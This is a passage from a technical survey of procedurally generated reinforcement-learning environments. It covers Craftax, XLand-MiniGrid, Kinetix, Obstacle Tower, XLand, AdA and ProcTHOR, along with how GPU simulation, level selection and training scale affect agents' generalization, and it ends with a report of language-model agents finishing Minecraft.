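The first agents did badly. PPO mastered most of the basic achievements, and adding memory helped with the next group, but no agent made progress on the two hardest groups. Bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations did not help, and one significantly lowered the return. Matthews and colleagues suspect that Craftax gives rewards often enough for agents to learn without a bonus, and that the bonus may only distract them. Most level-selection methods did no better than sampling levels at random. Even with 10 billion steps, PPO with memory barely improved and didn't get into the gnomish mines, the second floor below ground.

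### From 18% to 71%

In late 2025, the best commonly cited return was still only about 18% of the maximum, or 41 points. *CODE-SHARP*, published in February 2026, limited its tests to the first four floors because no trained agent was known to have gone deeper.

Cornelisse's agent, described in September 2026, scores 162 points, or 71%. It makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the fire realm, the seventh of the nine floors. It has 14 million weights, uses an LSTM for memory and trained with PPO for 20 billion steps. That is 20 times the standard budget, so its score doesn't belong in the same ranking as those of agents trained for a billion steps. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the 2024 agent with memory gained so little from 10 billion steps.

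To find out why Craftax is hard, Cornelisse let an untrained network play 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. The network entered the dungeon in 0.4% of them and never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. An agent therefore has to learn in stages, with each new skill letting it unlock further achievements by chance. For example, an agent that can reliably collect wood will sometimes place a table, and may then happen to make a pickaxe near it.

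A large training budget makes such accidents much more useful. An achievement that didn't occur in 1,000 episodes might still have a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode. Twenty billion steps contain at least 200,000 episodes, enough for it to happen about 20 times even if the agent never improved at it.

### What an achievement count measures

An agent's achievement count depends on how well it generalizes, explores and survives, so a low count could reflect a weakness in any of the three. Neither Crafter nor Craftax has a standard split between training and test worlds, which researchers would need to measure the generalization gap. They could create one by training agents on 200 fixed worlds and testing them on others, as in Procgen.

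Naderi and colleagues looked more directly for signs that their agent had learned the game's rules. They took 3,483 situations from new episodes in which the agent was about to mine a diamond, and compared each with edited versions that lacked the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both. In 95.6% of cases, the agent's critic, the network that predicts future reward, gave the highest value to the unedited version. The critic had evidently learned that a diamond is worth more to an agent with the right tool, and could apply this on new maps.

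The exploration an achievement requires depends on the map as well as on its prerequisites. In *SCALAR* (2026), most baseline agents enter the dungeon in 80% to 95% of Craftax episodes but collect a diamond in only 35% to 40% of Craftax-Classic episodes, although every Classic map has at least one. Both achievements require finding something on the map, and *SCALAR* attributes the difference to Craftax's smaller starting floor (48 × 48 squares), where agents often come across the way down before they die. Diamonds also require an iron pickaxe, so map size isn't the only cause.

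Comparing an achievement with its prerequisite can help locate a weakness. The experts made an iron pickaxe in 26 games and found a diamond in 12 of those, or 46%. Naderi and colleagues' agent, after 10 billion steps, found one in about 32% of the episodes in which it had the pickaxe. It still collected more diamonds overall than the experts because it almost always made the pickaxe. The comparison is rough because there were so few human games, but it suggests that the agent was better than the experts at making tools, not at finding diamonds.

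The agent missed some diamonds because it walked into lava, which it did in 69% of 10,000 test episodes and in 64% of those in which it had not found a diamond. Hafner had left out a penalty for death because losing health already reduces the reward. But in Craftax-Classic, stepping into lava ends the episode with no penalty, while starving subtracts 0.1 for each health point lost. In 99% of the lava deaths, the agent was low on food, water or energy just before it entered the lava, and in over half it still had full health.

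Discounting adds to the problem. With the γ of 0.99 used in training, losing a health point and regaining it 20 steps later gives a discounted reward of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.018. Once few achievements remain, the agent can expect a higher return from dying immediately than from staying alive. Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped walking into lava and did significantly better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. They trained only one agent with the penalty, but the result suggests that a flaw in the reward partly caused what looked like poor exploration.

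A low success rate can be a sign of progress. In Craftax, PPO with memory defeated zombies less often as it trained, because it had learned to leave for the dungeon and zombies live only above ground. The agent with the harmful exploration bonus was best at eating a plant, which PPO with memory ignored. In Crafter, a random agent wakes up from sleep in 94% of episodes, compared with 73% for the experts.

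*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) avoids some of these trade-offs by giving the agent one goal at a time. After a billion steps, the agent collected nine pieces of wood in 90% of attempts but a single sapphire in only 1%. It didn't have to choose between wood and sapphires, but its low success rate with sapphires could still be because it rarely finds one or because it dies on the way.

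## Running environments on GPUs for billions of steps

Long training runs on Craftax are practical because the game runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. In older suites such as Procgen, the agent's network runs on the GPU, but the game runs on the computer's main processor (CPU). At each step, the CPU works out the next state and sends the observation to the GPU, which sends back an action. Each chip is idle much of the time while the other works.

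JAX, a Python library that compiles programs for GPUs, makes the round trip unnecessary. Researchers write the game in JAX and compile it together with the learning algorithm, so the game's state never leaves the GPU. The GPU also runs thousands of copies of the game at once, each on its own level. Matthews and colleagues measured training speeds on a single desktop computer when they introduced Craftax. The last column is calculated from their figures:

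| Environment | Steps per second, with learning | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 405,618 | 41 minutes |
| Craftax | 266,961 | 62 minutes |
| Procgen | 7,638 | 36 hours |
| NetHack | 5,628 | 49 hours |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 7 days |

Part of this difference comes from the type of observation rather than the GPU. Crafter draws an image at every step, while the two Craftax games in this test gave the agent a list of numbers, which makes them about ten times as fast as their image versions. With images, Craftax-Classic's speedup over Crafter would fall from 257 times to roughly 25 times.

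The Kinetix project's physics engine, Jax2D, is a JAX rewrite of Box2D, which runs on the CPU. Matthews and colleagues found that when the engines ran alone, Jax2D was at best 4.5 times as fast as Box2D, and it was slower with fewer than 1,024 copies. When an agent was learning, Jax2D was over 30 times as fast. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the game and the learning on one chip, although the two tests also used different training software.

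### What a GPU demands of a generator

JAX requires the size of every array to be fixed before the program runs. A game can't keep a list of zombies that grows as more appear, so Craftax-Classic reserves space for three zombies, three cows and two skeletons. It simulates all eight at every step and discards the effects of those that don't exist.

All the copies must also run the same instructions. When the program reaches an "if", the GPU computes both outcomes for every copy and then picks the right one for each. This is wasteful for level generation, because a copy needs a new level only when its episode ends. A simple version of Craftax would generate nine new floors for every copy at every step and throw away over 99% of them.

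Craftax instead generates one new world for every 16 copies at each step. With 1,024 copies and episodes that average 200 steps, about five episodes end per step, and 64 new worlds are ready. The chance that more than 64 end at once is less than one in ten billion, and the only harm would be that some copies got the same world. This method roughly doubles the game's speed.

Generators that retry until a level passes a test are awkward for a similar reason. The number of attempts varies, and all the copies have to wait for the one that needs the most.

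### XLand-MiniGrid: new rules as well as new maps

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) avoids these limits by generating its tasks in advance. Its gridworlds look like MiniGrid's, but they vary the rules and the goal as well as the positions of objects, as DeepMind's XLand does. In one task, a blue pyramid and a purple square turn into a red circle when the agent puts them next to each other, and the goal is to put the red circle next to a green one. If the purple square ends up next to a yellow circle, the agent can no longer reach the goal in that attempt.

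The program stores each rule as a short row of numbers, one for the type of rule and the rest for the objects, and pads each row to a fixed length. A new set of rules is therefore new data for the same compiled program.

The generator works backwards. It picks a goal at random, then rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need. Only the objects at the start of each chain appear on the board. The generator also adds useless objects and "distractor" rules, which use up objects the agent needs. Since this process is too irregular for JAX, an ordinary program ran for over five hours to produce sets of a million different tasks each:

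| Task set | Depth of the chain | Most useful rules | Most distractor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| High | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Each goal or rule needs at most two objects, so a depth of 3 allows 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 useful rules. The maps vary much less, because the researcher chooses one of a few fixed layouts with one to nine rooms, and only the objects and most of the doors change between attempts.

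In the main experiments, the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal. It attempts the same task repeatedly and has to remember what it has found out. Researchers can still get the rules from the simulator. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to work out the exact sequence of subgoals for each task, then turns that sequence into text as an extra training target.

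Nikulin and colleagues trained PPO agents with memory at up to about a million steps per second on one A100 GPU. The speed fell to about 20,000 when the agents observed images instead of numbers. The researchers tested each agent on 4,096 tasks, with 25 attempts at each, and focused on the 20th percentile, the score that the agent matches or beats on 80% of tasks. Easy tasks can raise an average a lot but have little effect on this score. The agents did poorly by this measure, and training for much longer, a trillion steps over three days on eight GPUs, barely helped on the hardest set of tasks.

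### Unseen goals and unseen recipes

To test generalization, Nikulin and colleagues trained agents on only three types of goal: holding an object, standing next to one, and putting two objects next to each other. They then tested the agents on other types, such as putting one object directly above another. The agents scored far lower than in training, even in the trivial set, which has no rules to discover.

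The hidden goal makes this test hard. In training, an agent could meet every "next to" goal by putting two objects side by side, so it had no reason to try all four sides. Its search strategy may have worked very well on the training tasks and still be wrong for the new ones. The agent also had difficulty in another experiment, where it could see the goal and the rules. After training on 65,536 tasks from the medium set, it was given 1,024 new ones. It solved simple tasks, but its 20th-percentile score was close to zero.

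In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated the kinds of novelty more carefully. In their gridworld, Banyan, the agent combines objects according to a recipe it can't see. Researchers can vary the layout, the objects in the recipe, or the recipe's structure (which steps depend on which), while the rules for combining objects stay the same. The team trained agents while varying one of these three, then switched them to 10,000 new layouts, 10,000 new sets of objects, or 256 new structures.

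In all three cases, more variety in the first stage meant a smaller drop in success at the switch. When the agents had to keep learning through ten successive collections of tasks, a little variety helped, but agents with a lot of it levelled off at lower success rates on new tasks. The same thing happened in Kinetix. An agent with a good zero-shot score may therefore be worse at learning later tasks, and a test with no further training can't measure that.

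### Kinetix and its hand-made levels

Every Kinetix level is built from circles, convex polygons, joints (some with motors) and thrusters. The goal is always to bring the green and blue shapes together, but the agent can control almost any machine, from a car to a walking robot.

This variety suits a GPU because every level is the same kind of data, and a level with few parts leaves some of the reserved spaces empty. However, the program has to calculate a possible collision between every pair of shapes at every step, even if none of them touch. The largest levels have room for 16 shapes, which makes 120 pairs.

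The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and -1 for touching a red shape. It also receives a small reward when the green shape gets closer to the blue one and a small penalty when the distance grows. It observes the full state of the level, including the position, speed and friction of every part, so a single policy could in principle be optimal on every level.

Training uses levels from the random generator, and the main test uses 74 levels designed by people. The test levels include versions of well-known control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, as well as a catapult and a pinball table. The generator could in principle produce any of them, but it would very rarely produce a working pinball table. The test levels are therefore out-of-distribution, although they contain no new kinds of parts.

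### Choosing levels by learnability

To filter out the many trivial and impossible levels, Matthews and colleagues used a method called Sampling for Learnability, from Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*. If the agent solves a level in a share *p* of its attempts, the level's learnability is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

A level that the agent never solves has a learnability of 0 × 1 = 0. A level it solves half the time has a learnability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value. Levels it solves 90% of the time and levels it solves 10% of the time both have a learnability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

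Rutherford and colleagues explain *p*(1 − *p*) as the chance of a success to learn from, *p*, times the room for improvement, 1 − *p*. It is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is on that level.

In Kinetix, the method works as follows:

1. Generate 12,288 random levels and let the agent play each for 512 steps without learning.
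2. Keep the 1,024 levels with the highest learnability.
3. Train for 128 rounds, taking half the levels from this collection and half straight from the generator.
4. Discard the collection and start again.

Selecting levels takes about 6.3 million steps and the training that follows takes 67 million, so selection adds only about 9% to the number of steps. The extra steps might not be worthwhile on a slow simulator. The estimates of *p* are rough, because 512 steps may cover only a few episodes. If an agent's true success rate on a level is 10% and it plays two episodes, it has an 18% chance of winning exactly one, which would make the level appear to have the maximum learnability.

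The method can pass over solvable levels because the agent hasn't solved them yet, but those levels can still turn up in the random half of training. It also needs a clear success or failure in each episode, so it can't be applied directly to a game like Crafter, where an agent collects many separate rewards.

### Zero-shot and fine-tuning results

Matthews and colleagues trained a separate group of agents for each of three level sizes, for 5 billion steps each. On one L40S GPU, a billion steps took about 7 hours for small levels, 9 for medium and 14 for large.

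| Size | Most polygons, circles, joints and thrusters | Zero-shot results on hand-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5, 2, 1, 1 | solved most levels |
| Medium | 6, 3, 2, 2 | solved some, at a lower rate |
| Large | 12, 4, 6, 2 | improved slowly and unevenly |

Agents trained by random level sampling did worse at every size, and on large levels they did worse than an agent acting at random. Matthews and colleagues suspect that large random levels are more often impossible to solve, which leaves less for the agent to learn from.

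They also checked whether an agent trained on medium levels had learned to steer machines in general. They placed the blue shape out of reach at the top of the screen, so the best the agent could do was move directly beneath it. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven machine, and somewhat less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly generated machines, its position still tracked the blue shape's, though more loosely, so the skill can't come from memorizing a few designs.

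In the fine-tuning tests, agents could practise on the hand-made large levels. An agent that had already trained on random medium levels usually learned them faster than one that started from scratch. It mastered hard versions of two walking and hopping tasks that the other agent couldn't complete consistently, but it learned more slowly on one level with a thruster and large obstacles.

In the Car-Ramp level, a car must first back away from the target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Backing away loses reward, and agents trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. A general agent trained on large random levels solved it about 5% of the time without having seen it before, and solved it reliably after a little practice. Prior training made this kind of difference on only two of the 74 levels.

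Rutherford and colleagues object to hand-made test levels because the choice is arbitrary. They prefer to sample 10,000 solvable levels, find the small percentage on which an agent does worst, and test it again on those. This method measures how badly an agent can fail on levels from the generator, but not how it copes with levels the generator rarely makes. The method would also be hard to use in Kinetix, where there is no practical way to tell which levels are solvable.

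### A million parallel environments

With the original Kinetix setup, agents stop improving before ten billion steps and then get worse. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, raised the number of parallel environments from 2,048 to 1,048,576, spread over 128 GPUs. Their agents kept improving up to a trillion steps and ended with much higher scores. The gain was largest on large levels, while 65,536 environments seemed to be enough for small ones.

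Their explanation starts from how PPO works. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, adjusts the network to do better on that batch, and repeats. Each batch is only a sample, so part of the adjustment is noise. If the policy changes too much in each round, the noise keeps it moving around a good solution without ever reaching it.

The same thing happens in a much simpler problem. Suppose a program looks for the minimum of *x*² by repeatedly moving downhill, but each measurement of the slope has a random error with a standard deviation of 1:

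$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,(2x + \text{error})$$

With a step size η of 0.1, *x* soon stops getting closer to 0 and fluctuates around it at a typical distance of 0.17, however long the program runs. With a step size of 0.01, the distance falls to 0.05, but this takes about ten times as long. Averaging 100 measurements before each step, with a step size of 0.1, reduces the distance to 0.017 without slowing progress per step.

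Running more copies of the environment in parallel helps PPO because each batch is larger and so less noisy, and because the policy changes less per step of experience. With 256 steps per copy, the original setup updated its policy after about every 524,000 steps, and the new one after every 268 million. The trillion-step run therefore had only about 3,700 rounds of updates, compared with 19,000 in ten billion steps of the original setup.

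Beukman and colleagues tested this account on 512 simulated robots. When PPO's limit on policy changes was too loose, performance stalled even though the policy kept changing a lot. Tightening the limit made learning resume at once, and loosening it again lowered performance. This is strong evidence against the idea that the network had lost its ability to learn or that its experience contained nothing more to learn from. In Kinetix, a lower learning rate also prevented the early stall with only 8,192 copies, but made training too slow to be practical. Searching through more levels for learnable ones didn't prevent the stall.

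### Better optimization or better generalization?

The main scores in this study come from a fixed set of levels sampled from the training distribution. The generator almost never repeats a level, so these scores measure performance on new levels, but only of the kind the agent trained on. They show that the earlier stall was largely a failure of optimization, since the same basic algorithm, PPO, could learn far more from the same generator than the first results suggested. Researchers who compared two methods on the original setup might have been measuring how soon each one stalled.

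The evidence about other kinds of level is weaker. When Beukman and colleagues tested the same agents on the hand-made levels, more parallel copies again led to higher final scores, but the results were much noisier and came from only three training runs per setting. The hand-made levels also use the same parts and goal as the training levels. Leaving thrusters out of training and adding them at test time, for example, would show whether a trillion training steps help with a part the generator never produced.

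Training for a trillion steps doesn't guarantee progress in other environments either. The XLand-MiniGrid agent gained little from a trillion steps even though it already trained on 131,072 parallel copies of the environment, 64 times as many as the original Kinetix setup used. Beukman and colleagues studied only tasks with frequent rewards, such as Kinetix's reward for moving closer to the target. In XLand-MiniGrid, the agent gets no reward until it reaches a goal it can't see, so larger batches may add little for it to learn from.

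## Procedurally generated 3D worlds

Kinetix and the fastest gridworlds give the agent the state of the level as numbers. In a 3D world, the agent usually gets a picture from a camera that moves with it, so it can't see a key behind it or an enemy on the other side of a wall. The same door looks different up close, from the side and in dim light. Movement is also harder, because the agent has to aim, can catch on a corner, and may knock a ball down a slope, while a gridworld agent moves exactly one square at a time. An agent can therefore fail a 3D test because of its vision, memory or steering, even if it has understood the task.

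### What a third dimension costs

Rendering images and simulating physics takes time. One copy of Obstacle Tower, the game whose grammars generate floors with locks and keys, ran at about 101 steps per second on its lowest floor and 70 on floor 20, on a cloud machine with an older GPU. ProcTHOR, a generator of furnished houses, reached 8,599 steps per second in small houses and 3,208 in large ones, using eight GPUs and 120 parallel processes. At ProcTHOR's speeds, a billion steps take 32 to 87 hours, excluding learning, while Craftax takes about an hour on a desktop computer, including learning.

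Researchers also lose some control over the generator. In MiniGrid, they can change the colour of a key and leave everything else alone. Each of Obstacle Tower's visual themes has its own textures and shapes, so a drop in score under a new theme could come from either. Physics can also spoil a level that should work in theory. In one of the test tasks for XLand, DeepMind's family of 3D games, a rare bug put the object the agent needed out of reach.

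### Obstacle Tower: new layouts and new looks

In Obstacle Tower, the agent climbs as many floors as it can before it hits a hazard or runs out of time. Finishing a floor earns a reward of 1. An easier version adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key. The agent sees itself from behind and can walk, sidestep, turn the camera and jump, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations of actions.

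Juliani and colleagues proposed two tests of generalization. In the weak test, agents train on 100 seeds, each defining a whole tower, and then play five new towers five times each. The strong test also changes the theme, so agents trained in the "Ancient" and "Moorish" themes play in "Industrial".

The team trained PPO and Rainbow agents for 20 million steps with the easier rewards, on either one tower or 100. Fifteen Unity employees also played, with their first five minutes counting as training. The table shows the average number of floors completed:

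| Player | One fixed tower | New layouts | New layouts and theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on one tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Locked doors first appear on floor 5, and none of the agents trained on 100 towers learned to deal with them. Juliani and colleagues suspect that the agents needed a longer memory to keep track of which doors they had found locked. The Rainbow agent trained on one tower got further in that tower, probably by memorizing the way to the key.

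The best agent's score on new layouts fell by about three quarters when the theme was also new. Human scores fell by 40%, even though people could presumably still recognize doors, so the Industrial theme may simply be harder. Training an agent in that theme would have shown how much harder it is, but the team didn't do this. The human averages are also rough because the fifteen players were split across the three conditions.

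Unity ran a public contest on Obstacle Tower in 2019. The winner was Alex Nichol, who had led the work on the Sonic benchmark. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020) examines how far an agent can get by reinforcement learning alone, using a network without recurrent memory.

### XLand: a terrain, a goal and other players

An XLand task has three generated parts: the terrain and its objects, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players. The objects come in three colours and four shapes. Each episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is met. The agent observes its own goal but not the other players' goals or the reward.

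The generator builds goals from simple statements that one thing is near, on, held by or seen by another. It joins statements with "and" to form options, then joins the options with "or". One goal might be "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". Hide and seek needs only one statement per player. The seeker must see the hider, and the hider must stay out of the seeker's sight. Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 basic statements yield more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

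With that many games, the team needed a way to tell whether two of them were really different. It defined the distance between two goals as

$$\frac{\text{number of situations in which exactly one of the goals pays}}{\text{number of possible situations}}$$

where a situation says which of the basic statements are true. Take the goals "hold the sphere" and "hold the sphere and be near the cube". Two statements make four situations, and the goals disagree only when the player holds the sphere away from the cube, so the distance is 1/4. Two goals with different wording but the same meaning have a distance of 0.

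The test set pairs each of 1,678 combinations of terrain and game with seven sets of co-players, for 11,746 tasks. The co-players include one that stands still, one that acts at random and several that Stooke and colleagues had trained earlier in simpler versions of XLand. They also made a validation set to guide training, leaving out any terrain or game too close to one in the test set, and kept the training tasks from overlapping with either set.

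### Scoring thousands of different games

Procgen normalizes returns with fixed constants for each game, but nobody knows the best possible return in each of XLand's thousands of generated games. Stooke and colleagues instead divided the agent's return by that of the best known mixture of trained agents. If the mixture's return is 600 and the agent's is 450, the agent's normalized score is 75%. An agent with a return of 672 scores 112%.

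"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" reports percentiles of an agent's scores across tasks instead of an average, because an average can hide failures. An agent that scores 100% on 90% of tasks and 0% on the rest has an average of 90%, but its 5th percentile is 0%. The paper counts one agent as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile up to the median, and higher at one or more.

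The team trained agents only on tasks where the agent usually beat a random player but rarely did very well, and where the random player did badly. In one comparison, removing this filter lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. The team trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The rest were impossible, mostly because they required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand on a particular floor. A single lucky step out of 900 is enough to earn some reward, so the agent's scores relative to the reference agents are more informative. Its median score was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on nine tasks out of ten. But the reference agents were only the best the team had, so a score above 100% doesn't mean that the agent played well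 by human standards.

The team also designed 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and hide and seek. The agent's average return on these was 585 out of 900. One task put the target on a high floor with no ramp, a layout the training generator never produces. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. In another task, it had to arrange three cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle. It moved them around for about 50 seconds before finding the right order. Both episodes look like persistent trial and error. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may throw things around whenever it doesn't know what to do.

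The agent had clearer limits in a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, where a player is rewarded for holding a sphere only if the opponent isn't holding the colour that beats it. Against an opponent that always went for the yellow sphere, the agent learned to steal it but did not deliberately pick up the purple sphere, which beats yellow.

### AdA: learning a task within a few attempts

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes XLand 2.0, a successor to XLand designed to require trial and error. XLand 2.0 adds rules for combining objects, like those in XLand-MiniGrid, and can hide all or part of a rule. An agent can't know on its first attempt which objects a hidden rule combines.

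The team's agent, AdA, therefore gets several attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The terrain and objects reset after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed throughout the test, so any improvement must come from what it remembers. Its score on the first attempt measures zero-shot generalization, and the rise over later attempts measures adaptation.

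The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the training distribution and 30 hand-designed tasks. They compared its scores with those of a copy trained further on the test tasks. AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of the generated tasks. In a typical hand-designed task, it first tried different pairs of objects, then repeated the pair that worked and took shorter routes. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained to make only one, so learning to adapt did not hurt them.

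People who played the hand-designed tasks improved at about the same rate as AdA, or somewhat more slowly. This is the basis for the "human timescale" in the title. The comparison uses speed of improvement rather than scores because the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. On a few tasks, only people or only AdA succeeded. People could use one object as a tool to move another and AdA couldn't, probably because XLand's generator very rarely produces a task that requires it. AdA solved one task that people couldn't, likely because it required very precise control.

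AdA also shows that a count of levels can be misleading. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. A network may overfit to 200 million tasks because they combine only 4,000 terrains with 50,000 games. The larger pool combines 50,000 terrains with 500,000 games. AdA's main training run had 100 billion steps and each attempt took at least 75, so there can have been at most 1.3 billion attempts. AdA therefore never trained on most of the 25 billion tasks, but it must have trained on the same terrains thousands of times.

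### ProcTHOR: ten thousand furnished houses

XLand's terrains look like nothing outside a video game. For household robots, researchers had relied on rooms that artists built by hand or on 3D scans of real homes, and the largest of these collections had about a thousand scenes. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, generate houses instead:

1. The researcher specifies the rooms, such as one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room.
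2. The program cuts pieces from a rectangle to make the outline of the house and divides the inside into rooms.
3. It adds doors according to rules about which rooms should connect, then sets the lighting.
4. It places furniture on the floor, following notes on where each kind belongs. A fridge goes against a wall, and a dining table comes with its chairs. Enough floor has to stay clear for the agent to move around.
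5. It hangs windows and paintings on the walls, then puts small objects on surfaces, such as cups on a counter.

Artists still had to make the 1,633 objects that fill the houses. A computer with four GPUs then generated 10,000 training houses in an hour. Deitke and colleagues made another 1,000 houses for validation and 1,000 for testing. They split the objects too, so a test house can contain a sofa that no training house has.

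To measure the effect of the number of houses, researchers trained agents in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 houses to find a named kind of object, such as a bed. They stopped training each agent when it succeeded in 80% of training episodes, so all the agents had the same success rate in training. In the rooms of AI2-iTHOR, an older benchmark, their success rates were 29%, 42%, 53% and 65%, from fewest training houses to most. In RoboTHOR, another benchmark, the rates were 9%, 21%, 33% and 45%. Each tenfold increase in houses added about 12 percentage points on both benchmarks. On HM3D, which consists of scans of real homes, the rates were 2%, 10%, 5% and 10%, with no steady gain.

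The next table gives the success rates of fully trained agents on benchmarks that supply their own training rooms. The second column shows the best competing result that Deitke and colleagues list, and the third shows results for agents that trained only on ProcTHOR's houses.

| Benchmark | Competing agent | ProcTHOR only | ProcTHOR, then the benchmark's rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object, RoboTHOR | 47.0% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
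| Find an object, AI2-iTHOR | 68.4% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| Find an object, HM3D | 54.0% | 13.2% | 54.4% |
| Move an object with a robot arm | 29.2% | 37.9% | not reported |
| Restore a room's arrangement | 7.1% | 3.8% | 7.4% |

On three of the five benchmarks, agents that had never seen the benchmark's rooms beat agents that had trained in them. All three belong to the same family of simulators as ProcTHOR, which takes many of its objects from AI2-THOR, so the layouts were new but the graphics style and physics were largely familiar. On the scans, the same training was nearly useless until the agents had also trained on scans. Generating more houses therefore seems to help agents with new floor plans far more than with a new visual style, much as in Obstacle Tower.

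Adding variety to the generator may therefore help more than adding levels. Jestel and colleagues found some support for this with their simulated robots, though in flat 2D maps. With the same number of training steps, robots trained on all four kinds of map reached the goal in 91.5% of test maps on average, compared with 86.1% for the best of those trained on a single kind.

### The suites side by side

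| Suite | What the generator varies | Training levels | Test levels | Main test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle Tower | floor plan, rooms, lighting, theme | 100 towers | 5 new towers, in a familiar or new theme | best agent 3.4 floors, or 0.8 in a new theme |
| XLand | terrain, goals, co-players | about 700,000 games | 11,746 held-out tasks | median 112% of reference agents |
| XLand 2.0 | terrain, goals, hidden rules | pool of 25 billion tasks | 1,000 generated tasks and 30 made by hand | over 80% of generated tasks improve with more attempts |
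| ProcTHOR | floor plan, furniture, materials, lighting | 10,000 houses | rooms from other benchmarks | 55% success on RoboTHOR, 13% on HM3D |

The last column can't be used to rank the suites by difficulty because each suite scores agents differently, whether by number of floors, against other agents, against the agent's own earlier attempts, or by success rate. Only Obstacle Tower and XLand 2.0 have human scores on the same tests.

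### Worlds from text prompts and video models

Newer generators need less work from artists and programmers. Arena 5.0, which Jestel and colleagues mention, uses a network similar to a language model to turn a text prompt into a 3D scene where a robot has to move among people. A learned video model replaces the simulator with a neural network that predicts the next frame from the previous frames and the player's action, so the world exists only as a stream of images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates such worlds from a written description, and a user can explore them for a few minutes.

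Such a model could supply the visual variety that ProcTHOR lacks, but it is poorly suited to measuring generalization. An ordinary simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether the agent has reached the bed. Generated video has no such record, so a person or another model has to judge whether the agent succeeded. The world may also change when the agent looks away. Kim and colleagues saw objects duplicate and vanish in a learned model of Crafter, a far simpler game. If an agent fails because a key has vanished when it returns, the failure doesn't show how well the agent generalizes.

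### Four agents finish Minecraft

Minecraft has generated 3D worlds from seeds for much longer than any of these suites. Finishing the game requires killing the Ender Dragon, which takes a long chain of steps across three regions. DreamerV3, which learns from rewards with no prior knowledge, got as far as collecting diamonds.

In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues reported that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes, starting in a randomly generated world that nobody had scouted. The agents had diamonds within two hours. They received the objective and general instructions on working methods, but no roles or strategy. They talked through the game's chat, kept shared notes and wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters.

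One episode shows how they coped with an unfamiliar map. The portal to the dragon lies in an underground stronghold, and an item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest one when thrown. An agent threw two from different places, **p**₁ and **p**₂, recorded their directions, **u**₁ and **u**₂, and solved

$$\mathbf{p}_1 + t_1\mathbf{u}_1 = \mathbf{p}_2 + t_2\mathbf{u}_2$$

for the point where the two lines cross. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room. The method works in any world, while the answer is different in each.

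The fight took nearly 14 hours. The dragon killed the agents 69 times, and for much of the fight they didn't realize that crystals on top of the surrounding pillars kept healing it. Once one of them worked this out, they climbed the pillars on stacks of dirt and destroyed all ten crystals. In total, the agents died 605 times. A player who dies in Minecraft loses some time and perhaps equipment but can try again, whereas dying in NetHack ends the game, so the run was closer to AdA's repeated attempts than to a zero-shot test.

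The agents also avoided most of what makes a 3D world hard. They received no images. Instead, a software library gave their programs an exact list of nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock, and planned their walking routes. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen, as DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent does in many 3D games, remains much harder. The game was also set to Easy, which weakens monsters and prevents starvation. The model already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft, as GPT-6 Astra did of NetHack.

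A single win shows that such a team can finish the game under these conditions, and because the world was random, the team could not have memorized a route. But one win is weak evidence of how often the team would succeed. The team won on the first launch the researchers tried, but a team with a 10% success rate would also do that one time in ten. Some worlds are easier than others, and in this one an agent found plenty of the lava the team needed for a portal in a nearby village. At introductory list prices, the players' use of the model cost about $520 up to the win. Twenty more worlds would cost roughly $10,000, and winning all of them would be good evidence of a success rate above 86%.

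## Whether held-out levels are new enough

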